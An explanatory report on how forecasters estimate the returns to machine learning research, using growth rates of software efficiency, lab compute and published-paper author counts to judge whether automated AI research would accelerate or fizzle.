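# Estimating the returns to machine learning research from published papers and lab compute

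## What the returns to research are and why forecasters estimate them

The returns to research, written r, are the number of times a technology's efficiency doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. Economists have estimated r for computer chips, crops and whole economies. AI forecasters now estimate it for machine learning software, meaning the algorithms, data and training methods that determine how much performance a developer gets from a given amount of hardware.

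Forecasters estimate the returns to research to judge whether each improvement in AI software would make the next one come sooner or later. AI systems already do some of the work of AI research, and they may come to do all of it. That would create a feedback loop in which better software leads to more research, since the same computers could run more copies of the AI researcher. But each improvement also uses up an idea, and the remaining ideas tend to be harder to find. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill ask how much progress would speed up if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, all worked on advancing AI. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses the researcher Ajeya Cotra's terms "foom" for progress that keeps accelerating and "fizzle"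 for progress that slows down.

Nobody has yet observed a fully automated research programme from start to finish, so forecasters use the record of human research. If software improved at a steady pace while the effort behind it kept growing, the growth in effort shows how fast the work was getting harder. AI researchers would presumably face the same difficulty.

### The Jones law of motion

Most estimates start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the productivity of an economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software in this form:

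(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ A^(−β) I^λ

Here A is software efficiency, or how little compute (computing work) a fixed level of performance takes relative to a starting year. If A has gone from 1 to 4, the same performance now takes a quarter of the original compute. Research effort, I, covers everything that goes into finding improvements, chiefly researchers' work and the compute they use for experiments. The left-hand side is the growth rate of A, written g_A, which is the yearly change in A's natural logarithm. If A doubles every year, g_A is ln 2, about 0.69, and if A triples every year, g_A is ln 3, about 1.10. The constant θ only sets the scale and drops out of what follows.

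The exponent λ measures how much research speeds up when more people work at the same time. At λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. Below 1, it brings a smaller increase, because researchers duplicate each other's work and spend time coordinating. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls this the stepping-on-toes effect. At λ = 0.5, doubling the effort speeds progress up by only 41%.

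The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find, which Ord calls fishing out. At β = 0.5, the same number of researchers produces half the original growth rate once efficiency has quadrupled. At β = 0, improvements don't get harder to find, and a constant number of researchers could keep efficiency growing exponentially indefinitely. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested the β = 0 case on chips, crops, medicines and the accounts of listed companies, and rejected it almost everywhere. They found that doubling the density of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

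The returns to research are the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, where λ measures the gain from extra effort and β measures how fast the work gets harder.

### From the law to a ratio of growth rates

Measuring λ and β separately takes a lot of data. Their ratio has a shortcut. Suppose efficiency and effort both grow at constant rates, a state that economists call balanced growth. Take logarithms of both sides of the law:

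ln g_A = ln θ − β ln A + λ ln I

Now ask how each term changes over time. The left-hand side does not change, because g_A is constant. On the right, ln A rises at the rate g_A and ln I at the rate g_I. So 0 = −β g_A + λ g_I, and therefore

r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

The growth-ratio estimate of r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Bloom and colleagues used this method with λ set to 1 and reported β, which in that case is the inverse of r. Erdil and colleagues call it the naive method and prefer statistical fits where the data allow.

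In a hypothetical case, efficiency doubles every year and effort doubles every two years, so g_A is 0.69, g_I is 0.35 and r is 2. Exponents of λ = 1 and β = 0.5 would produce this pattern. Over two years, the doubling of effort would by itself double the growth rate, but efficiency also quadruples, which halves the growth rate and leaves it unchanged overall. Exponents of λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25 would produce the same pattern, so the growth ratio can't be used to tell the two pairs apart. This doesn't affect the forecasting question, which depends only on r.

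Research productivity, in the sense of growth per researcher, is different from r, and it can fall quickly even where r is high. Between 1971 and 2014 research productivity in chips fell by 6.8% a year, faster than the 5.3% a year that Bloom and colleagues found for the American economy as a whole. But chip density grew at 35% a year while the number of researchers grew at about 7%, which makes β about 0.2 and r about 5. For the whole economy they put β at 3.4, so r is about 0.3. Productivity per researcher fell so quickly in chips because the industry kept adding researchers, and it kept getting large gains in chip density from them.

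The shortcut misleads when growth is not steady. If effort in the invented case suddenly starts doubling every year, efficiency growth climbs gradually from 0.69 towards a new steady rate of 1.39. Dividing efficiency growth by effort growth right after the change gives 0.69/0.69 = 1, half the true value. A sudden slowdown in effort growth would make the estimate too high. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) accept balanced growth as a reasonable description of the past, since measured efficiency has grown fairly smoothly, but they do not expect it to last if AI starts to speed up research.

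### Why the threshold is one

Now let AI do the research. Effort becomes the stock of compute that runs the AI researchers, c, times the efficiency with which they run, so I = cA. Substituting this into the Jones law gives

g_A = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

With compute fixed, if λ is larger than β (that is, if r is above 1), the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls, and if r is exactly 1, it stays constant.

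*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a Forethought report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes the same point with a toy model and no exponents. In the model, all progress consists of writing papers. It starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. Each doubling of efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers that the same hardware can run. The only thing that varies is how many more papers each doubling needs than the last.

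| Papers needed, relative to the last doubling | Papers for the first three doublings | AI researchers at work | Months taken | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as many | 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2 times as many | 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 times as many | 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.71 |

The workforce doubles each time, so the race is between that doubling and the growth in the number of papers. If the number of papers rises by a factor k, then r is 1/log₂ k, which gives the last column. (Forethought defines r over the running total of effort rather than its current level. When effort grows exponentially, the total and the level grow at the same rate, and the two definitions agree.)

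In the bottom row, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. The times add up to eight months, so in the model efficiency becomes infinite at month eight. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes in this end point; the usual view is that the model stops fitting reality before then. Ord also shows that the end point depends on the choice of equation. For example, if A grows at the rate A log A, it grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite. It therefore seems safer to treat r > 1 as a condition for acceleration and to put little weight on the date.

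How far r is from the threshold matters, as well as which side it is on. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes a month. Forethought calculates that at r = 0.7 each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Progress slows, but software still improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. At r = 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

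Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, 1 + λ − β, which is the exponent on A once AI does all the research. This exponent crosses 1 at the same point as λ/β, but their values generally differ. For example, with λ = 1 and β = 0.5, Ord's exponent is 1.5 and the returns to research are 2.

### What the threshold takes for granted

The substitution I = cA carries most of the argument, and it needs two things to be true.

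The threshold of r = 1 applies only if AI replaces all the research effort that the estimator measured. If people still do some of the research, doubling A less than doubles I, and the threshold rises. For example, if effort grows by only half a percent for each one percent gain in efficiency, r must exceed 2. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* treats compute for experiments as a separate input that stays fixed while AI labour grows, which raises a similar problem.

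Cunningham and colleagues write the general condition as a product of three terms that must exceed 1: r, the response of research effort to AI capability, and the response of capability to efficiency. They estimate r as ln 3/ln 3 = 1, using rough figures in which efficiency and research effort each triple every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and estimate that the response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported a fourfold speed-up from AI, which is about 9% for each of the 16 points that models had gained since early 2025. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. So an r of 1 was not enough for a self-sustaining loop in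 September 2026, although they expect the response of research effort to be rising.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, drops the assumption of full automation and lets the share of tasks that AI can do grow over time. This replaces the single threshold with two conditions. Returns measured on efficiency must exceed 1, and the share of tasks that only humans can do must shrink fast enough. Both are needed because efficiency gains alone leave research limited by the tasks that only humans can do, while automating more tasks without efficiency gains spreads the same compute over more tasks.

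The other requirement is that A measure how efficiently AI researchers use compute when they run. Much of the evidence is instead about the compute needed to train a model. A discovery that halves training compute but leaves running compute unchanged adds no researchers to the workforce. Epoch AI concedes that for this reason the r = 1 threshold does not always mean much for its own estimates, some of which rest on training efficiency in image recognition and on how much data a game-playing system needs. Forethought replies that developers can use the compute saved in training to build larger and more capable models, and it expects the compute needed to run models to have fallen at a roughly similar rate. The reply is plausible, but nobody has measured well how many additional researchers a given gain in capability is worth. Tadepalli's main figure avoids this conversion because it is the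 fall in the compute needed to run a model that reaches a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science.

### Which way errors push the estimate

Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grew at 0.92 a year and effort at 0.86. Dividing the first by the second gives r = 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. If effort had instead grown at 1.00 a year, r would be 0.92, which is below the threshold of 1 and implies a fizzle. When central estimates are this close to the threshold, a small measurement error in one direction can matter more to the forecast than a larger error in the other.

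Because r is growth in output divided by growth in effort, overstating growth in effort lowers the estimate of r, and overstating growth in output raises it. Understating either one has the opposite effect.

The estimate of r depends on how fast research input grows, so an error in the level of input does no harm if it stays proportionally constant. A survey that misses half of all researchers every year still gives the correct g_I. But if coverage changes over time, the estimate is biased. In the earlier invented case, r is 2 and effort doubles every 24 months. If an estimator uses published papers as a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for effort, but researchers have been writing more papers each, so that papers double every 18 months, the estimate of r is 1.5. Leaving out an input that grew faster than the rest has the opposite effect, making g_I too low and r too high.

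These errors enter through choices that anyone estimating r has to make, in roughly this order. The first is what counts as an improvement in software and how to measure it. The second is whether to measure effort by papers and authors across a whole field or by staff and compute inside the leading labs. If both people and compute count, the third is how much weight to give each. The fourth is how much of the progress to attribute to research outside the group being counted, in universities, rival companies or neighbouring fields. The last is whether it is enough to divide the growth rate of output by that of effort, or whether the data support fitting the full law, with an allowance for the measurement error there may be in both series.

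## Measuring the output: how fast machine learning software improves

Developers have improved their methods and increased their compute at the same time, so a newer model beats an older one for both reasons. The growth rate of software efficiency should include only the gains from better methods. Researchers have three main ways to remove the effect of compute.

### Compute needed to reach a fixed score

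The oldest method holds performance fixed. The researcher picks a benchmark score, finds the least training compute that reached it in each year, and measures how fast that amount falls. Hernandez and Brown did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Their target was the accuracy that AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, had reached on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. By 2019 developers could reach it with 1/44 of the compute. Efficiency therefore grew at a rate of ln 44 / 7, or 0.54 a year, over the seven years. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) gives the same result as a doubling every 16 months, or 0.52 a year.

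A later target is the text-prediction error of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to reach it by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or 0.94 natural log units a year.

This method needs no theory of how compute turns into performance, but the estimate depends on the target chosen. Hernandez and Brown quote a 2013 survey by Grace, who compared software gains with hardware gains in fields such as go and physics simulation. Grace thought the software figures were probably optimistic, because people notice problems where progress is fast, and problems with good measures tend to improve quickly. That kind of selection raises the estimate of r.

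For language models, there are many possible capability targets and few models near each one. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher fitted a line for each level of a capability index, using the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach it. A weighted average of the slopes gave progress of about 60× a year, while the median gave 16×. An estimate from a single pair of models can be absurd. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Epoch AI's Anson Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Annualized, that is 5^12, or about 240 million× a year.

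### Progress that compute does not explain

The second way uses all the models at once. Suppose that, among models from the same year, each tripling of compute adds 10 points to a score, and that models trained on equal compute gain 10 points from one year to the next. A year of better software is then worth as much as a tripling of compute, so g_A is 1.10. In general, the researcher fits

score = a + b (ln T + g_A t)

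where T is training compute and t is the release date. The fit gives one coefficient for compute, b, and one for the date, b times g_A. Dividing the second coefficient by b leaves g_A. Economists measure productivity in much the same way, as growth in output that growth in inputs does not explain.

In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They replaced compute with its two components, model size and the amount of training data. Tadepalli reports that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. Efficiency therefore grew 2.7 times a year, a growth rate of 0.99. Most later writers round this to 3 times a year, a growth rate of 1.10. If research effort also triples every year, the rounding raises r from 0.90 to 1.

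The fit assumed that every lab had equally good software on any given date. Ho now calls this clearly false. Labs with more compute may also have better methods, and the regression then can't cleanly separate the effects of the two. Parker Whitfill argued that this could make the estimate too high or too low, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than estimated. A rerun on updated data also widened the interval to between 1.5 and 64 times a year.

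Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, tried to get around the problem by estimating the effect of compute separately. They used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each trained in several sizes with nearly the same methods. They measured performance by time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. Within the families, a 1% increase in compute went with a 0.454% longer horizon. The horizon of leading models doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a continuous growth rate of 1.19 a year. Compute and software together must therefore have grown at a rate of about 1.19/0.454, or 2.6 a year. Compute accounts for roughly half of that. The remaining 1.27 is software, which means software improved by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

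The subtraction magnifies any error in the slope. With a slope of 0.40, the same record would imply an improvement of about 5 times a year, and with 0.50, about 2.8 times. The 95% interval runs from 2 to 37 times a year, and the slope is estimated from only two families of open models.

### Joining many benchmarks into one index

Once the best models score close to 100% on a benchmark, it can't measure further progress, and few benchmarks have lasted long enough to show a trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, addresses this by putting many benchmarks on one scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimates a capability for each model, and a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark. The slope describes how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. Because many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks,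 the method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common.

The index then replaces the single score. On the Epoch scale, doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. Suppose the best model gains 15 points in a year in which training compute triples. A 15-point gain corresponds to about ten times as much effective compute (software efficiency times training compute), so software efficiency must have improved by a factor of 10/3, or about 3.3.

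A longer record reduces the noise, but the estimate still depends heavily on the statistical method. Ho reports that, on the same benchmark data, the main approach gave a 6-fold improvement per year, an ordinary regression gave 20-fold, and the fixed-capability method gave about 10-fold, with individual cases ranging from 2- to 400-fold.

### What the range of estimates does to r

The estimates also differ in which stages of training they cover. Some cover only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Others try to cover all of training, including post-training, the later stages such as teaching the model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers. The last column of the table divides each growth rate by ln 3, the growth in effort that Cunningham and colleagues assume.

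| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year | Growth rate | r if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Pretraining | 3× (1.5 to 64) | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Whole stack, from time horizons | 3.5× (2 to 37) | 1.25 | 1.14 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining, from a benchmark index | 6× (2 to 50) | 1.79 | 1.63 |
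| Ho | Whole stack, a best guess | 10× (2 to 50) | 2.30 | 2.10 |

With effort held fixed, raising the estimate of software progress from 3 to 10 times a year multiplies r by about 2.1, because r is proportional to the logarithm of that estimate (ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.30/1.10). This is less than the several-fold increase Ho expected. Ho's 80% interval, from 2 to 50 times a year, gives an r between 0.63 and 3.56.

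The figure of 10 is a personal judgement, which Ho says is liable to change from day to day. Some independent evidence supports fast progress. The open model gpt-oss-20b, for example, does far better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge after about the same amount of training compute, which implies progress of 2 to 5 times a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three figures: the pretraining regression, a guess of about 4 times a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and an estimate of about 3 times a year from the prices of running models. Their halving times are close, at 8, 6 and 7½ months respectively. But pretraining compute and running prices are different quantities, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

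The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's paper of October 2026, is 0.92 a year, or about 2.5 times a year. It is lower than anything in the table, but it is an average of four older estimates, not a new measurement. A running-efficiency estimate of 1.17 has half the weight, and the other half is split equally among the pretraining regression (0.99), an estimate for image recognition (0.92) and a figure of only 0.09 for gains that do not depend on the scale of training. Tadepalli's r of 1.07 is close to the threshold in good part because of the 0.09. Leaving that figure out and keeping the other proportions would raise the average to 1.08 and r to 1.26.

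### Gains that grow with the size of the training run

The 0.09 comes from experiments that cast doubt on the usual assumption that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in every training run, large or small. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this assumption on small Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They removed known improvements one at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains, including the gain from replacing the older LSTM type of network, predicts a 21.7-fold reduction in compute, but all the changes combined produced only a 7.9-fold reduction.

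They then trained Transformers and LSTMs at several sizes. As the performance target became harder, the Transformer's advantage grew from 7.9 to 29 times. Extrapolating to the compute that developers used in 2017 gives an advantage of about 77 times. A second change also helped more at large scale. In 2022, the Chinchilla study corrected a rule that had led developers to put too much of their compute into larger models and too little into more data.

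At 2023 levels of compute, the extrapolated gain since 2012 is 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. The two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10^16 arithmetic operations, tiny by current standards, the gain over the same years is only about 20 times, or 1.3 times a year. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the research as showing gains of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the frontier.

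This matters for r because the software feedback loop is supposed to work with compute held fixed. Cunningham and colleagues compare two equations for capability, C. The usual one, C = A·T, multiplies software efficiency, A, by training compute, T. The other, C = min(A,T)·T, is an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to use them.

Suppose training compute quadruples every year, from 1 to 4 to 16, and capability goes from 1 to 16 to 256. An estimator who uses the usual equation divides capability by compute, gets 1, 4 and 16 for A, and concludes that software also quadruples every year. Now suppose compute stays at 16. If the usual equation is right and research continues at the same pace, A reaches 64 the next year and capability reaches 1,024. But the same history fits the alternative equation if algorithms were always ahead of compute. In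 that case capability was the square of compute, so it stays at 256 however good the algorithms become, and the estimator has credited researchers with gains that came entirely from larger training runs.

Scale dependence also makes the growth rate depend on which model is the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that get larger but include no new inventions. All of them use a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each piece of text. Their efficiency appears to grow by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind at each larger size. The growth rate is zero when the baseline is an ordinary Transformer, because the advantage over it is a constant factor of two.

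The evidence for scale dependence is good but narrow. The largest Transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the main result extrapolates over several orders of magnitude of compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) looked for the same effect in released models by testing whether the return to compute on a knowledge benchmark had risen since late 2022. The estimated changes were all positive, but none was statistically significant. This is consistent with the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that changes made to the Transformer since 2017 hardly affect how it scales. The GPT-2 figure is harder to reconcile with slow progress at small scale. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, and a small one, yet the training time needed to match it fell by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Better data may explain some of this, since Gundlach and colleagues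 ran no experiments on data, and a fixed, well-known target is also easy to tune for.

Even if past gains depended on scale, future ones might not. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs found algorithms suited to large runs because they were building large runs. If compute were fixed, researchers (human or AI) would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of what they have. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) accepts that scale dependence counts against an explosion but expects the effect to be small for figures that labs measure themselves. Labs probably compare their methods every few months, and a comparison over so short a period, at the same scale, leaves out most of what an old invention gains from later growth in compute. Public estimates often compare methods that are ten years apart, so Davidson's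 argument doesn't apply to them.

Scale dependence makes r too high in the public estimates, but counting only the scale-independent gains, as the 0.09 figure does, makes it too low. By Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 77 at 2017 levels of compute. Research produced that gain, and only the later increase came from scaling. On their figures, the rate at fixed compute lies between 0.09 a year and the full 0.74 a year (a factor of 2.1), but no published estimate shows where in that range.

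### Better data or better algorithms

If software improved 10-fold each year, it would have improved about a million-fold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho doubts that better algorithms alone could explain this, since the two models have broadly similar designs. Much of the difference may lie in the data. Developers used to train on barely filtered web pages but now use heavily processed text, much of it generated by other models and aimed at the tasks they care about. Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025, and Ho puts the data-related spending of OpenAI and Anthropic in the billions.

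The statistical evidence on the split is weak. When Ho and colleagues divided their pretraining estimate into parts, most of the progress appeared to come from using data more efficiently rather than from getting the same performance from smaller models. But the intervals were very wide, and small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result. In a large comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, although that study reported a tenfold gain for its new dataset.

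Models improved in the year before Ho wrote, even though training compute grew little. Better data explains this more easily than algorithmic improvements that depend on scale.

Software efficiency includes data by definition, so progress through data is real progress. But an estimate is biased if it counts the gains from data as output and leaves spending on data out of research effort. If that spending grew faster than staff and compute, measured effort grew more slowly than actual effort, and the estimate of r is too high. The kind of data work behind the gains also matters. Cunningham and colleagues think filtering pretraining text was probably a one-time boost. Post-training data may be easier to keep producing, and AI systems could help build the practice environments in which models learn by trial and error.

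Producing training data can also require compute that estimates miss. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Estimates usually count only the small model's compute, so they show a gain of more than thirty times. This overstates what software can do with a fixed amount of compute, because someone must first train the larger model.

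### Missing compute figures, post-training and tuned benchmarks

Developers have published little about the compute behind their models since 2024, so outsiders have to guess. If the guesses for recent models are too low, software appears to have improved faster than it did. Understating compute by half at the end of a four-year record adds ln 2 / 4, or 0.17, to the yearly growth rate. With effort tripling each year, that raises r by 0.16. Guesses that are too high have the opposite effect, and they can result from the old assumption that each new model used more compute than the last. That assumption fails for GPT-5, which used less training compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Random errors tend to raise a regression's estimate of software progress. They weaken the measured relation between compute and scores, and because compute has risen over time, the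 fit attributes some of its effect to the date. Dropping the uncertain models doesn't solve the problem. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* expects that leaving out proprietary models usually makes the estimate too low.

Estimates that cover only pretraining leave out a large part of recent work, which makes the resulting estimate of r too low. A 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues, cited by Ho, found that individual post-training techniques typically improved models as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. The only yearly rate for post-training is an informal estimate of 3 times a year from Anthropic, which gave no reasoning for it. If that were right, and if the gains multiplied with those from pretraining, the combined improvement would be 9 times a year. This is close to Ho's guess, but separate gains often don't multiply, as the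 experiments on Transformers showed.

Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved scores on some science and mathematics tests about as much as ten times more pretraining compute would have. If the method started a period of faster progress, a rate estimated on data up to 2023 is too low for the present. But the gain may have been a single jump, in which case a rate estimated across it is too high for the years after.

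Recent scores are some evidence of faster progress. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026, above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. GPT-6 Astra led in September with 166. At 4.5 points per doubling, the eight-point gain corresponds to 3.4 times as much effective compute in about two months. How much of this came from software is unknown, because the two models come from different companies and neither comparison includes their training compute. Research effort may also have grown faster, in which case g_A could rise with no change in r.

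Tuning, by contrast, can inflate the estimate. When developers train a model to do well on the tests that people watch, the measured gain exceeds the gain in useful ability. An index of many benchmarks reduces the effect of tuning for any one of them, but it helps little if developers tune for all the well-known ones. Ho would lower the estimate only slightly for this, because models carry over some of what they learn to other work. For r, the relevant ability is AI research, which few of the benchmarks test directly.

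### Training, running and sample efficiency

Most of these figures describe training, but the feedback loop depends on how efficiently models run. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimated progress in running efficiency from prices between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens (pieces of text) each model used on a benchmark by the lowest available price, and measured how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell. For the best-value models, the cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

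Part of that fall has nothing to do with software. To remove the effect of shrinking profit margins, they looked only at open-weight models, which sell close to cost because any company can host them. They then divided by the improvement in hardware prices, which left a fall of about 3 times a year. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports a later finding that AI prices at a given level of performance are falling faster than those of any other transformative technology in history. Those raw prices would need the same corrections before anyone could use them to estimate r.

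Rates vary widely around the average. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell by a factor of only 1.7. These are growth rates of 3.43 and 0.53, before any correction for hardware and margins. Meanwhile, the cost of running the very best models rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, as developers built larger models that reason for longer. If AI research needs the best model available, the same hardware may support fewer AI researchers each year even as every fixed level of ability gets cheaper.

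With the effort growth of 0.86 in Tadepalli's paper, r is 1.36 if output is measured by running efficiency on GPQA Diamond (1.17 a year) and 1.15 if it is measured by pretraining efficiency (0.99). Neither is wrong, since they measure different kinds of efficiency. But developers can trade one for the other, and Tadepalli cites an estimate that 10 to 100 times more training compute can cut running compute by about a factor of 10. Some of the measured gain in running efficiency may therefore come from more training compute, which would make 1.36 too high for a world in which compute is fixed.

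In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat training efficiency and running efficiency as two separate stocks, each with its own returns to research. More capable models help improve both, and running models more efficiently provides more AI labour for research on training. In their model, this feedback from running efficiency can make progress accelerate even when the training loop alone is too weak to do so. Anyone estimating a single r must therefore choose which stock it describes.

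A third quantity, sample efficiency, measures how little data a model needs to reach a given performance. Training compute is roughly proportional to the size of the model times the data it processes, so a method that halves the data without changing the size also halves the compute. But a developer can also save data by training on the same examples many times, which saves no compute. In that case sample efficiency rises faster than training efficiency, and an r based on sample efficiency is too high for a lab limited by compute. Sample efficiency would be the better measure for a lab running out of data. There is very little published evidence on it for language models, mainly the unstable split between data and model size in the 2024 regression.

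### What one average growth rate hides

In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the move from LSTMs to Transformers alone accounts for 72% of the logarithmic gain. A single rate for 2012 to 2023 suggests steady progress, but the smooth trend may come more from steady growth in compute, which kept raising the value of Transformers, than from a steady supply of new inventions.

Suppose that efficiency doubles every year for ten years, and that in one of those years a single invention adds a further factor of ten. The average growth rate is 0.92. If effort grows at 0.86, r is 1.07 over the full ten years, 0.81 over the nine ordinary years, and 3.5 in the exceptional year. A forecaster who uses the ten-year figure assumes that AI researchers will make one such invention for every decade's worth of research at the old pace, and the average alone doesn't support that assumption.

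The two growth rates also need to cover the same years. Tadepalli acknowledges that the staff figures mostly begin in late 2022, while the running-efficiency figures begin in April 2024 and the training figures go back to 2012. If labs added staff faster after 2022 than before, dividing a long-run rate of progress by this recent growth in effort makes r too low. Dividing the fast progress of 2025 and 2026 by staff growth from a period of slower hiring would make r too high.

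## Measuring research effort from published papers and researcher counts

The growth-ratio estimate also requires a growth rate for research effort, which is easiest to get from the published literature. Papers list their dates, authors and subjects, and the record goes back decades and covers the whole world rather than a few companies. But the analyst must first decide which papers belong to the field, and that decision can change r several-fold.

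### From subject tags to a growth rate

Erdil and colleagues took their counts from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly papers that labels each paper with subject tags, called concepts. For each kind of software, they selected papers that had a particular tag, or in some cases both of two tags. They counted the unique authors on those papers each year, so someone with five papers in a year counts once. They used the growth rate of that count as g_I.

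A paper counted as computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images, only if it had both the "computer vision" and "deep learning" tags. One tag was enough for each of the other fields: reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error; SAT solvers, programs that look for a way to make a logical formula true; and linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that their results are sensitive to these choices and that they had too little data to choose in a more principled way.

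Ho and Whitfill repeated the exercise for computer vision and reinforcement learning with the same tags, and added language models, for which a paper had to carry both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". They describe their measure as the number of papers, because more productive researchers publish more and should count for more. However, they also call it the same approach as in previous work, although the earlier paper counted authors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), which relies on their results, describes the measure as unique authors. The number of papers and the number of authors can grow at different rates, so anyone reusing the results should check which one the code counts.

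| Field | Source | Measure of effort | Growth-ratio estimate | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | Authors | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
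| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | – | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | – | between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | Papers | – | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

The medians come from a Bayesian fit to a single average rate of software progress per field, which is one reason the intervals are so wide. Only two of the seven intervals, those for SAT solvers and language models, lie entirely above 1.

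SAT solvers have the highest r even though their efficiency doubled only every two years, compared with every nine months for computer vision. Their r is high because few people joined the field. The growth ratio implies that the author count rose by less than 9% a year. The output figure is also the least reliable of the set, because Erdil and colleagues derived it by combining another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the two-year doubling of Moore's law. If algorithms contributed more than hardware, r is even higher.

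Forecasts already use these counts. Chan and colleagues averaged Ho and Whitfill's exponents over the three AI fields, which gave λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and calculated that full automation would raise the pace of progress tenfold within about 17 months. A λ above 1 means that doubling the researchers more than doubles the pace, which Ho and Whitfill themselves call unrealistic. Halving both exponents leaves r at 1.39 but lengthens the calculated time to about 32 months. Paper counts may therefore help show which side of the threshold r is on, but they are much less useful for predicting dates.

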